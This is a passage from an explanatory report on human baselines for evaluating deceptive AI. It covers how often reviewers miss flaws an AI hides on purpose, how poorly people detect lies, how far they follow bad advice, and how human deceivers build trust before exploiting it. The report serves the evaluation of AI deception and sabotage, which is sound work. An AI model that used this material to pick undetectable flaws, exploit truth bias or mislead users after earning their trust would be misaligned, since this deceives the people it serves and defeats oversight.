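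Using the same share of flawed items in both groups keeps the comparison fair, but the excess error may still be different in real work. If reviewers in the test miss 10% of ordinary flaws, an AI that hides its flaws well could raise the miss rate by up to 90 percentage points. If reviewers miss 31% in practice, it could raise the rate by at most 69 points.

A kind of flaw can also be rare even when flaws in general are not. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed data from a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at catching common bugs may still miss a kind of flaw they almost never see.

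These figures come from people searching pictures, often within seconds. Reading a code change takes much longer, so the miss rate there may not triple. A direct test would give some reviewers a realistic share of flawed items, although at 2% each reviewer would have to check 50 items for every flaw. Telling these reviewers after each item whether they were right would probably exaggerate the effect, since reviewers at work seldom find out so soon.

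Evaluators cannot easily remove the effect either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce it, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

### Planted errors and deliberately hidden ones

One objection to all these experiments is that researchers don't try very hard to hide the errors they plant, whereas a saboteur would choose the flaws that reviewers are least likely to notice. In Braz and colleagues' 2021 experiment, developers missed one weakness 35% of the time and another with the same root cause 79% of the time, which suggests that the choice of flaw could matter a lot. Peer review has also failed to stop deliberate fraud. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* gives the example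 of two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that the journal *Science* published. Such cases can't be turned into a miss rate, because nobody knows how many frauds remain undiscovered.

As the objection says, planted errors are a poor measure of how often sabotage succeeds, but they can serve as a baseline if they resemble the mistakes people make unintentionally. The limited evidence on this is reassuring. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. Reviewers found a quarter to a third of planted errors, so planted errors do not seem unusually hard to spot. However, reporting deficiencies are a different kind of fault, and Schroter and colleagues note that BMJ reviewers would not normally see papers as bad as the ones with planted errors. Some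 of their reviewers also discovered that the papers came from published articles, and either assumed that they must be good or realised that someone had corrupted them and searched harder.

To find out how much an AI gains by hiding its flaws, an evaluator could compare how often reviewers miss them with how often they miss honest human mistakes and flaws that people hid on purpose, all of similar type and seriousness. Suppose reviewers missed 60% of the honest mistakes, 75% of the flaws hidden by people and 70% of those hidden by the AI. The AI's excess error would be 10 percentage points relative to the honest mistakes and −5 points relative to the flaws hidden by people.

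## How well do people tell lies from truth?

In experiments with human speakers, people miss about half of all lies and suspect more than a third of honest statements. These rates can serve as a baseline when a persuasion evaluation asks participants whether they found the AI suspicious. Evaluators may ask this because participants who notice that a persuader is trying to deceive them can sometimes avoid a wrong decision.

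### Accuracy in experiments

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people judged 16 speakers, who each made one statement lasting about 52 seconds. Half the statements were lies, and the judges had no special training or equipment. On average, people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

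These results vary little between experiments. Groups of judges averaged above 50% accuracy in more than three quarters of cases and above 60% in fewer than one in seven. The best group reached 73%, but Bond and DePaulo attributed such scores to chance, because extreme results came mostly from experiments with few judgments. Unpublished experiments gave almost the same accuracy as published ones, so selective publication doesn't explain the average either. In 20 direct comparisons, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, court judges and auditors, did no better than other people.

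The format made some difference. People who saw a video without sound were barely better than chance, while people who read a transcript did about as well as those who could hear the speaker. The transcript result makes the research more relevant to AI systems, which people mostly talk to in writing, but all the speakers in these experiments were human.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, attributes people's poor lie detection mainly to how similarly liars and honest people behave, and less to judges looking for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes. The communication researcher Timothy Levine suggests that judges beat chance only because a few people are terrible liars. The averages fit this idea. If 13% of liars gave themselves away to everyone, and judges suspected 39% of all other speakers whether or not they were lying, judges would catch about 47% of lies (0.13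 + 0.87 × 0.39) and believe 61% of truths. Other explanations could produce the same two averages, so this doesn't prove Levine's.

### Truth bias and the truth default

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis called about 57% of statements true, although in most experiments only half were. This is *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than false. It appears to be stronger in conversation. Judges who talked to the speaker called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for judges who watched the speaker talk to someone else. Participants who chat with an AI also talk to the speaker directly, so they may be more trusting than people who only read the transcript.

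Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) explains this by proposing that people usually accept a statement without considering that it might be a lie, and start to consider it only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. Even then, they need further evidence before they conclude that the speaker is lying. If they don't find it, they eventually go back to believing the speaker.

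To test this, Clare and Levine showed people true and false statements, some plausible and some not, and asked some of them to list their thoughts before anyone mentioned honesty. Fewer than 5% wrote anything about whether the speaker was honest, though more may have had doubts they didn't write down. Levine (2021) also notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that psychologists often have research assistants pose as fellow participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine concludes that people who have no reason to think about lying detect almost none of the lies they hear, rather than 47%.

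Street's Adaptive Lie Detector account instead explains truth bias as the result of informed guessing. When a speaker's behaviour tells them little, people rely on what they know about the situation, and in most situations most people are honest. This account could have different implications for AI than Levine's. If Street is right, someone who believes that chatbots often make things up should be sceptical of them from the start, whereas on Levine's theory that person may still accept what a chatbot writes until something makes them consider that it could be deceptive.

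If an evaluator asks after every message whether the AI is being truthful, the question itself will probably make participants more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. Asking only once, after the final decision, avoids influencing that decision, but people may then claim doubts they didn't have at the time.

*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 679 people, in which neither a general willingness to trust others nor a belief that most people are trustworthy predicted how often people judged statements true. In the first study, 265 people in Britain answered questions about how much they trusted others, and later judged 37 hard-to-verify statements, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". However, this study presented the statements without a speaker, so there was nobody to trust or distrust.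 Earlier research cited in the paper found that trusting people showed more truth bias when they judged speakers, but found no difference in overall accuracy.

### When lies are rare

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of truths and lies. In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine reanalyzes their data and explains that overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies, because people judge truths more accurately than lies. The average of 54% therefore applies only when people lie half the time.

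Park and Levine had expressed this as a formula in 2001:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

When judges correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy rises linearly with the share of statements that are true. If half the statements are true, accuracy is 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 54%. If nine in ten are true, it is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1 = 59.6%, although the judges are no better at telling truths from lies.

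The same change makes suspicion far less reliable. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges would suspect 47 of the lies and 351 of the truths, so only about 12% of their suspicions (47 of 398) would be correct.

| Lies per 100 statements | Overall accuracy | Suspicions that are correct | Accuracy of believing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 48.4% | 92% | 10% |
| 50 | 54.0% | 55% | 50% |
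| 10 | 59.6% | 12% | 90% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 1% | 99% |

At these rates, someone who believed everything would be right more often than the average judge if fewer than about 45% of statements were lies. This is why Levine considers truth bias sensible and not a flaw in reasoning. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and believing one fraudster can do more harm than doubting many honest people.

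The formula also assumes that people suspect a fixed share of truths and a fixed share of lies, but these shares may change with how common lies are. In the visual-search experiments described earlier, people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. A similar reluctance to suspect lies would reduce false alarms, but it would hardly make suspicion more reliable. If people wrongly suspected only 5% of honest statements and were no better at telling lies from truth, they would catch only about 7% of lies. With one lie in ten statements, about 14% of their suspicions would be correct.

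Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, both for people who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. The correlation averaged 0.61.

Burgoon disputes the model in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015). According to a reply, *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, Burgoon's theory is that people are sensitive to whether the other person is lying, and that a live conversation changes how well they detect it. In Park and Levine's theory, truth bias makes people insensitive to whether someone is lying, so the share of lies affects their accuracy with or without a conversation. The evidence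 so far favours Park and Levine. Bond and DePaulo also found that conversation partners and onlookers did not differ significantly in their ability to tell lies from truth in experiments that compared them directly.

A persuasion evaluation in which half the participants talk to a deceptive AI has the same limitation as the laboratory experiments. Most of the participants' suspicions could be correct, even though most suspicions would be false alarms among users whose assistants are nearly always honest.

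### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

A measure that does not depend on the share of lies has to treat lies and truths separately. Here, the *hit rate* is the share of lies that people suspect, 47%, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of truths they suspect, 39%. The sensitivity formula used above for visual search combines the two. Psychologists usually write it as d′, pronounced "d-prime":

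d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) ≈ −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

A d′ of zero would mean that people suspect truths as often as lies. At a d′ of 0.20, a random lie would seem less honest than a random truth about 56% of the time. The people who searched pictures for tools had a d′ of about 3.7. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. Much of the difference between 0.20 and 0.24 comes from rounding the two rates used to calculate 0.20.

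Their headline figure is a *d* of about 0.40, twice the d′ of 0.20, but the two measure different things. To calculate *d*, they subtracted the share of lies that judges called true from the share of truths that judges called true, then divided the result by a standard deviation, usually one that reflects how much judges differ from each other. With the rounded averages, the difference is 61 − 53 = 8 percentage points. If each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, luck alone gives each share a standard deviation of about 17 points, so *d* is 8 ÷ 17, or nearly 0.5. If each judge hears 32 of each, the standard deviation falls to about 9 points and *d* nearly doubles, even though the judges are no better at spotting lies and d′ is still 0.20.

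Bond and DePaulo point out that a *d* of 0.40 is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. That is a good reason to think the ability is real, but not to rely on it, because a judge with this ability still misses more than half of the lies.

The false-alarm rate matters just as much when the speaker is an AI. Suppose that in one test, 60% of participants suspect an AI that is trying to deceive them, and 55% of similar participants suspect an honest AI. In a second test, the figures are 30% and 10%. Participants in the first test suspect the deceptive AI twice as often as those in the second, but they suspect the honest AI almost as often as the deceptive one. Participants in the second test are much better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 0.76, compared with about 0.13 in the first.

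In experiments where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths. The correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53. Bond and DePaulo conclude that experiments differ mainly in how suspicious the judges are, not in how well they can tell lies from truth.

An evaluator who reports how many people suspected a deceptive AI therefore also needs to report how many suspected an honest one. Both groups should answer the same question at the same point in the same task. If one group rates the AI's honesty on a scale and the other only gets a comment box, the first will probably report more suspicion whatever the AI did.

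### What warnings do

McCornack and Levine (1990), in *When Lovers Become Leery*, tested whether making people suspicious helps them detect a partner's lies. In their experiment with 107 unmarried couples, suspicion substantially improved detection under certain conditions.

Levine later interpreted this result differently. Warnings reduce truth bias without eliminating it, so people catch more lies but also doubt more truths. In a later experiment by Kim and Levine, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, review other experiments on suspicion and find mixed effects on accuracy. They suggest that some of these experiments found no effect because they didn't separate the results for truths and lies.

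Suppose a warning raises the hit rate from 47% to 57% and the false-alarm rate from 39% to 49%. With equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy stays at 54%, and d′ stays at 0.20. But if only one statement in ten is a lie, accuracy falls from 59.6% to 51.6%. The warning can still be worthwhile if lies are very harmful, but an evaluator who tests it only on people with a deceptive AI will miss the increase in false alarms.

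Stel and colleagues argue that distrust can make people worse at telling lies from truth. They showed 93 students eight videos of people who denied stealing money, half of whom were lying. Some students narrowed their eyes while watching, which was meant to make them distrustful, and others opened their eyes wide, which was meant to make them trusting. The students who narrowed their eyes rated the honest people as more deceptive than the liars, while those who opened their eyes wide rated the liars as more deceptive. Stel and colleagues attribute this partly to distrustful people relying more on false signs of lying.

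Levine doubts this result because hundreds of others show people doing slightly better than chance, not far worse. The signs people rely on are mostly useless, which should lead them to guess rather than be consistently wrong. Levine suspects that the people in the videos were unusual. Some honest people look shifty and some liars look sincere, and with only four liars and four honest people, one or two such people could reverse the result. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend the finding. Whoever is right about distrust, the problem of having too few people in the videos could also affect a persuasion evaluation that shows everyone the same few AI conversations. Recruiting more participants would not make up for having too few conversations.

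If a consent form mentions that an AI might mislead participants, it also warns them by accident, giving them a reason for suspicion that ordinary users don't have. Giving both groups the same form keeps the comparison fair, but both may still be more suspicious than people outside the test. Participants can also become suspicious when they catch the persuader in an error, which may make them less compliant later.

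### Lies outside the laboratory

Critics say these experiments reveal little about serious lies. Many of the lies were trivial, the liars had little to lose, and the judges heard a short statement with almost no context. Someone who lies to avoid prison might give more away than a student who lies about liking a film.

Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to romantic partners and lies during criminal interrogations, and that accuracy remains within a few percentage points of 50%. In about 40% of the groups they analysed, the speakers had some incentive to be believed. In experiments that varied the incentive, lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers had one, but comparisons between experiments showed no such difference. Motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so high stakes may lead people to disbelieve more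 true statements as well as more lies.

The lack of context is a stronger objection, and Bond and DePaulo agree with it. Their judges had to decide on the spot, without knowing the speaker's motives or being able to check anything. When other researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie in real life, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence, other people or a confession.

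Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises people to ignore a speaker's manner and compare the speaker's claims with other evidence. Someone who investigates first can ask better questions and check the answers. In one set of experiments, experts who could question possible cheaters freely were right more than 90% of the time, compared with the 54% typical of people who only watch and listen.

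However, questioning helps only if the questions are good. In *Deception detection and question effects* (Levine, 2023), 81 South Korean students judged interviews with Americans. Their accuracy was around 30% with some types of question and up to 65% with others. *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine's summary of his research, reports that merely hearing someone answer questions makes people more likely to believe them, without making their judgments more accurate. Being able to question an AI could therefore make users more confident without making them any safer.

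A persuasion evaluation can produce too much or too little deception, depending on how much participants can find out. If they can't search the web, consult anyone or return to the question later, they can't use the methods by which people usually discover lies. An AI might then mislead many participants whom a quick search would have corrected. But searching helps only if people think to do it, and the truth-default research suggests that many won't.

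Discovering a lie later doesn't always undo the harm. Someone who learns the truth a month after sending money to a fraudster may never get the money back. The research on how people discover lies also leaves out undiscovered lies, because people can't describe a deception they still believe. Stel and colleagues cite studies of everyday life in which most deceptions went undiscovered.

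## How much do people rely on advice, including bad advice?

People sometimes follow advice even from someone they distrust. Research on advice mostly measures how far people move towards what an adviser tells them, without examining the adviser's honesty. Most advisers in these experiments mean well, so the results can serve as a baseline for people who have ordinary, honest help.

### The judge-advisor experiment

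In the standard experiment, called the *judge-advisor system*, a participant estimates a number, sees an estimate from another person or a computer, and then gives a final estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger, for example, asked students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. They showed the students another estimate for each date, let them answer again, and paid a small bonus for accuracy.

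The *weight of advice* is how far the person moves towards the adviser, where 0 is not at all and 1 is all the way:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose two towns are 110 miles apart. A person first estimates 100 miles, and a bad adviser says 200. If the person gives the advice a weight of 0.37, their final estimate is 100 + 0.37 × (200 − 100) = 137. Their error grows from 10 miles to 27, even though they stayed closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. If the adviser had said 120, the same weight would have reduced the error to less than 3 miles.

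*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that, on average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Correcting for unpublished results lowers these three figures to 29%, 36% and 41%. They may still be slightly too high, because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero.

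If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates usually gives the best answer, so each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. People tend to give good advice less weight than that. The same caution limits the damage from bad advice, but not by much, since people still moved about a third of the way towards the estimates of advisers they had reason to think were poor.

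Psychologists disagree about why people discount advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Another is that their first estimate acts as an anchor. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the first explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In one experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw their own answers next to another participant's. For one country, the researchers presented an invented number as the person's own answer, and the person's real answer as the other participant's. About three quarters of the participants did not notice, and these participants favoured the invented number. They discounted their real answer because they believed it came from someone else, whatever reasons they had originally had for it.

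In an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, which Trouche and colleagues cite, people who could not form their own opinion before getting advice used the advice in a largely unbiased way. This supports the earlier point that committing to a first estimate makes people less open to advice.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

The descriptions in these experiments clearly affected people, but it is less clear how well people can judge the advice itself. Bailey and colleagues conclude that perceived accuracy, but not actual accuracy, predicts reliance. Their evidence that actual accuracy doesn't predict reliance is thin. They could determine the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, so they left it out of the analysis that compared predictors. When they examined it separately, it did predict reliance.

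Two descriptions of an AI's accuracy can have different effects even if they contain the same information. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified cell samples with help from an AI that gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample. On those samples, people made errors 13% of the time if told the AI was wrong in 20% of cases, 20% of the time if told it was right in 80% of cases, and 29% of the time if told nothing. The descriptions made no apparent difference when the AI was right.

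People need to know something about a subject to judge advice by its content, but they usually seek advice on things they don't know. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered the 30 difficult questions alone and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first conversation was about a question the student had answered confidently. When the AI disagreed with the student, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% if it was arguing for a wrong one. On questions that students were unsure about, being right gave the AI no significant advantage. In the first experiment, it succeeded 76% of the time with right answers and 82% with wrong ones.

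People also treat confidence as a sign of quality. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then decided again. The researchers gave each person seven advisers and set their accuracy and confidence relative to that person's own. In the first experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. They gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but also to more confident ones that were no more accurate.

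This made them much less accurate than they could have been when the adviser was good. An adviser that was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant raised the participant's accuracy by 16 points. Participants could have gained another 12 points by making the best possible use of the same information, according to a statistical model. An adviser that was 20 points less accurate did not lower participants' accuracy. In a second experiment, participants were told each adviser's accuracy and confidence in advance, and the results were much the same. People's main difficulty was therefore combining the information rather than obtaining it.

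### Ignoring, adopting and averaging

A mean weight of advice does not show how many people the advice misled. Suppose a hundred people correctly estimate that two towns are 100 miles apart, hear an adviser say 200, and then have to decide whether the distance is more than 120 miles. If each of them moves 37% of the way toward the adviser's figure, all 100 end up at 137 and answer wrongly. If 37 of them adopt the advice completely and 63 ignore it, the mean weight is still 0.37, but only 37 people answer wrongly. If the question is instead whether the distance is more than 150 miles, nobody answers wrongly in the first case, and 37 people still do in the second.

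Real groups contain a mixture of these strategies. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies with a model that splits advice-taking into two steps. In the model, people first decide whether to keep their own estimate, adopt the adviser's or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. In each study, the weights clustered around three values, and people differed in how often they chose one estimate outright instead of averaging. Compromise is the most common response across advice experiments, and complete adoption is fairly rare, but in some experiments people reject advice more often than they compromise.

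Part of this pattern can come from researchers' usual practice of counting weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate the proportions of two colours in a display, see a computer's recommendation and estimate again. 26% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1, probably because people cannot place a slider exactly. Trimming those weights created peaks at 0 and 1 that were not in the original data, and most participants seem to have simply averaged their first estimate with the computer's. But in an earlier study by Soll and Larrick, under 5% of weights fell outside the range, so the peaks there were mostly real. Love and colleagues' participants also made the same kind of judgment about a hundred times and learned the right answer each time, which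 may have encouraged them to settle on one strategy.

### When more is at stake

Most advice experiments use students who have little to lose. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed a Norwegian television show in which contestants could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. The 49 contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and tried to get closer to the truth than the average viewer. They could ask for advice three times per show, from family and friends, celebrities or viewers in their home town.

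The contestants gave this advice an average weight of 0.58. They adopted it completely 22% of the time and rejected it completely 12% of the time, whereas people in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite adopted advice completely 2–13% of the time and rejected it completely 25–60% of the time. High stakes may not explain the difference, because contestants with more money at stake in the final round did not give advice more weight. Other possible reasons are that the questions were unusually strange and that contestants had to respond to some advisers face to face on national television. Family doctors in the study by Pálfi and colleagues had nothing at stake when they estimated hypothetical patients' risk of cancer, but they gave an algorithm's advice a similar weight, 0.54.

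The advice hardly helped the contestants. Their estimates were off by an average of 22% of the scale, about the same as if they had ignored it. In 117 of 147 cases, the contestant and adviser had erred in the same direction, so averaging could not cancel out their errors. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people with an honest adviser will make fewer errors than people alone.

Small payments for accuracy reduced reliance on AI advice in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In the second experiment, people without AI were right 28% of the time and people who could consult it were right 10% of the time. When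 each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, people without AI were right 33% of the time and people with access to it 17%. People offered money also consulted the AI on slightly fewer of the six questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4.

Participants could also answer "I don't know". In the first experiment, they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the second, access to the AI made participants less accurate but raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. An evaluation that forces everyone to choose an answer would not detect that bad advice can lead people to give a confident wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know".

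### How trust changes with feedback

People rely less on an adviser once they find out that it has been wrong. Love and colleagues gave their participants accurate recommendations, then inaccurate ones, then accurate ones again. The average weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32, then rose to only 0.46. By the last phase, people's first estimates had become more accurate, but their final estimates were less accurate than in the first phase, so their remaining distrust reduced their accuracy. They were also slow to notice when the advice became inaccurate, giving the first inaccurate recommendation a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the accurate one just before it.

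The inaccurate recommendations did little harm. They were off by an average of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for people's first estimates, but people's final estimates were off by only 2.8. The recommendations were too high about as often as they were too low, so they often offset people's errors. A persuader who argues for a wrong answer always pushes in the same direction, so experiments with inaccurate advisers probably underestimate the harm that a deliberately misleading adviser could do.

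Jones and colleagues tested what happens when an AI repeatedly argues for wrong answers. The AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students and in none of them with others. In their third experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, which was about a question the student had answered correctly with high confidence.

| What students learned after each conversation | Persuaded by an AI that had always been right | Persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong |
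|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback on the right answers, students gave a consistently wrong AI about as much credit as a consistently right one, and the difference was not significant. When the fifth question was one that students were unsure about, the AI persuaded about nine in ten of them, whether its earlier answers had been right or wrong.

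Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls as people see evidence of errors, rather than building gradually. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the table suggests that trust can also grow. Among students who dealt with a reliable AI, 67% of those who could verify its record later accepted a wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who could not. An AI that gives good advice until people trust it might therefore mislead more of them than a single conversation with a stranger would suggest.

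Feedback showed students that the AI was wrong but not why. In the first experiment, students rated a consistently wrong AI as about equally likely to have made honest errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) and to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Students could therefore learn to avoid bad advice without recognising deception, so an evaluator who counts only accusations of lying will miss some of the ways people protect themselves.

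### The same wrong advice under a human or an AI label

If people trust AI more or less than they trust other people, labeling advice as coming from AI could change how many people it misleads. Experimenters test this by giving everyone the same advice and varying only its stated source.

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. Each physician received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the physicians read that it came from an AI and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists and other physicians were both about 40 percentage points more accurate with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, although radiologists rated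 the advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists got both of the cases with inaccurate advice wrong, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues infer that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice, but two cases per person are too few to show this. The radiologists' overall error rate on these cases was about 50%. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of getting each case wrong, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right by luck alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, provides better evidence that expertise helps. It reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice.

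Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice, because they wanted to compare AI with the help physicians already get from colleagues. Their 40-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran a similar test with members of the public, who looked for broken bones in X-rays. In the first experiment, 46 people agreed with the advice 82% of the time when it was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong. They were thus correct 82% of the time with right advice and 74% with wrong advice, a gap of only 8 points. The researchers had picked the fractures that were easiest to see, so participants could check the advice for themselves. People took about a tenth of a second longer to respond to advice with an AI label, but they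 agreed with it as often. The same was true in a second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

Labels have less consistent effects on what people say about advice:

- In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated correct advice more highly when it had an AI label.
- In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who judged the reasoning in written comments gave higher ratings for trust and overall quality under a human label.
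- In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the way the advice was written mattered more than correct labels did. People preferred expert-style to AI-style advice on eight of ten measures.

Since the radiologists' ratings and diagnoses did not match, such ratings are a poor guide to how many people will follow bad advice.

Jones and colleagues found a larger difference in their fourth experiment, in which AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages, so the AI may have done better because it argued better rather than because students trusted AI more.

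## How often do human deceivers succeed?

Evaluators need to know how often human deceivers succeed before they can judge whether an AI misleads more people than a human would. Published rates range from under 2% to 78%, largely because researchers have counted different things, such as choices in a game, answers to a question and clicks on a link.

### Games in which lying pays

Economists often study deception with the *sender–receiver game*, which Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005. Two options split money differently between two players, and only the sender knows the amounts. The sender tells the receiver that one of the options will earn the receiver more. The receiver then picks an option, which decides what both players get. Usually the option that pays the receiver more pays the sender less, so an honest sender who is believed earns less than a successful liar.

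In Gneezy's experiment, 36% of senders lied when a lie could earn them $1 and cost the receiver $1. When the same $1 gain could cost the receiver $10, 17% lied, and 52% lied when they could gain $10 and the receiver could lose $10. Receivers followed the message 78% of the time.

A receiver with no message would have to guess, and would pick the worse option half the time. If receivers follow true and false messages equally often, which is likely when they cannot tell them apart, they pick the worse option 78% of the time after a lie and 22% of the time after the truth. A lie then raises the error rate by 28 percentage points compared with no message and by 56 points compared with an honest one. These receivers had little reason to be suspicious, because they did not know that the sender would profit from their mistake.

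*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig) combined 565 experiments on dishonesty, including many sender–receiver games. On average, 51% of the messages in those games were false. The share of false messages was about one percentage point higher for each extra dollar senders could gain, and about one point lower for each extra dollar receivers could lose. It was 14 points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory, after adjusting for other differences.

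The 51% measures how often people choose to lie, not how often their lies work. Google DeepMind's researchers call the first propensity and the second efficacy. The figure is irrelevant to a persuasion evaluation in which every persuader is told to argue for the wrong answer, but it could be a baseline for a test of how often an AI lies when lying would help it reach a goal.

Even for that purpose, the average is a weak guide. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue that such averages mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. Their examples come from another part of the same meta-analysis, on tasks in which people privately flip a coin and report the result. The meta-analysis counted one project, which tempted people to lie for a chocolate, as 48 separate experiments. Counting it once would have raised the average share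 of liars in coin-flip tasks from 30% to 35%. The average for sender–receiver games must also depend on the stakes researchers chose.

Research on what makes people more or less honest may also be unreliable. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 statistical tests from the articles in the meta-analysis and estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. This is a reason to distrust claims that a particular incentive or reminder changes how often people lie, but it is weaker evidence about whether lying is common in these games.

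### Deceiving without a direct lie

Counting false messages misses some of the deception in these games. Gerlach and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter in which some senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe them. Senders in *Deceptive Communication* could also stay silent, claim ignorance or tell part of the truth instead of lying. They preferred evasion to lying, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. Receivers' choices depended heavily on the wording.

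A sender who meets the same receiver repeatedly can also build up trust before exploiting it. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, one period of the game counted for much more than the others. About 28% of senders told the truth in every earlier period and then lied in that one. Receivers as a group trusted these senders too much in the important period, although they learned to some extent after playing the game several times. A one-question evaluation cannot detect this tactic. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that it could also work for an AI.

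### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sometimes earn more if their clients choose badly. A common remedy is to make them disclose the conflict of interest, so that clients can allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can backfire. People generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure could make the advice more biased.

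An invented example shows how these two effects combine. A client has to estimate the value of a jar of coins worth $15, and the adviser earns more if the estimate is high.

| | Adviser says | Client subtracts | Client's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
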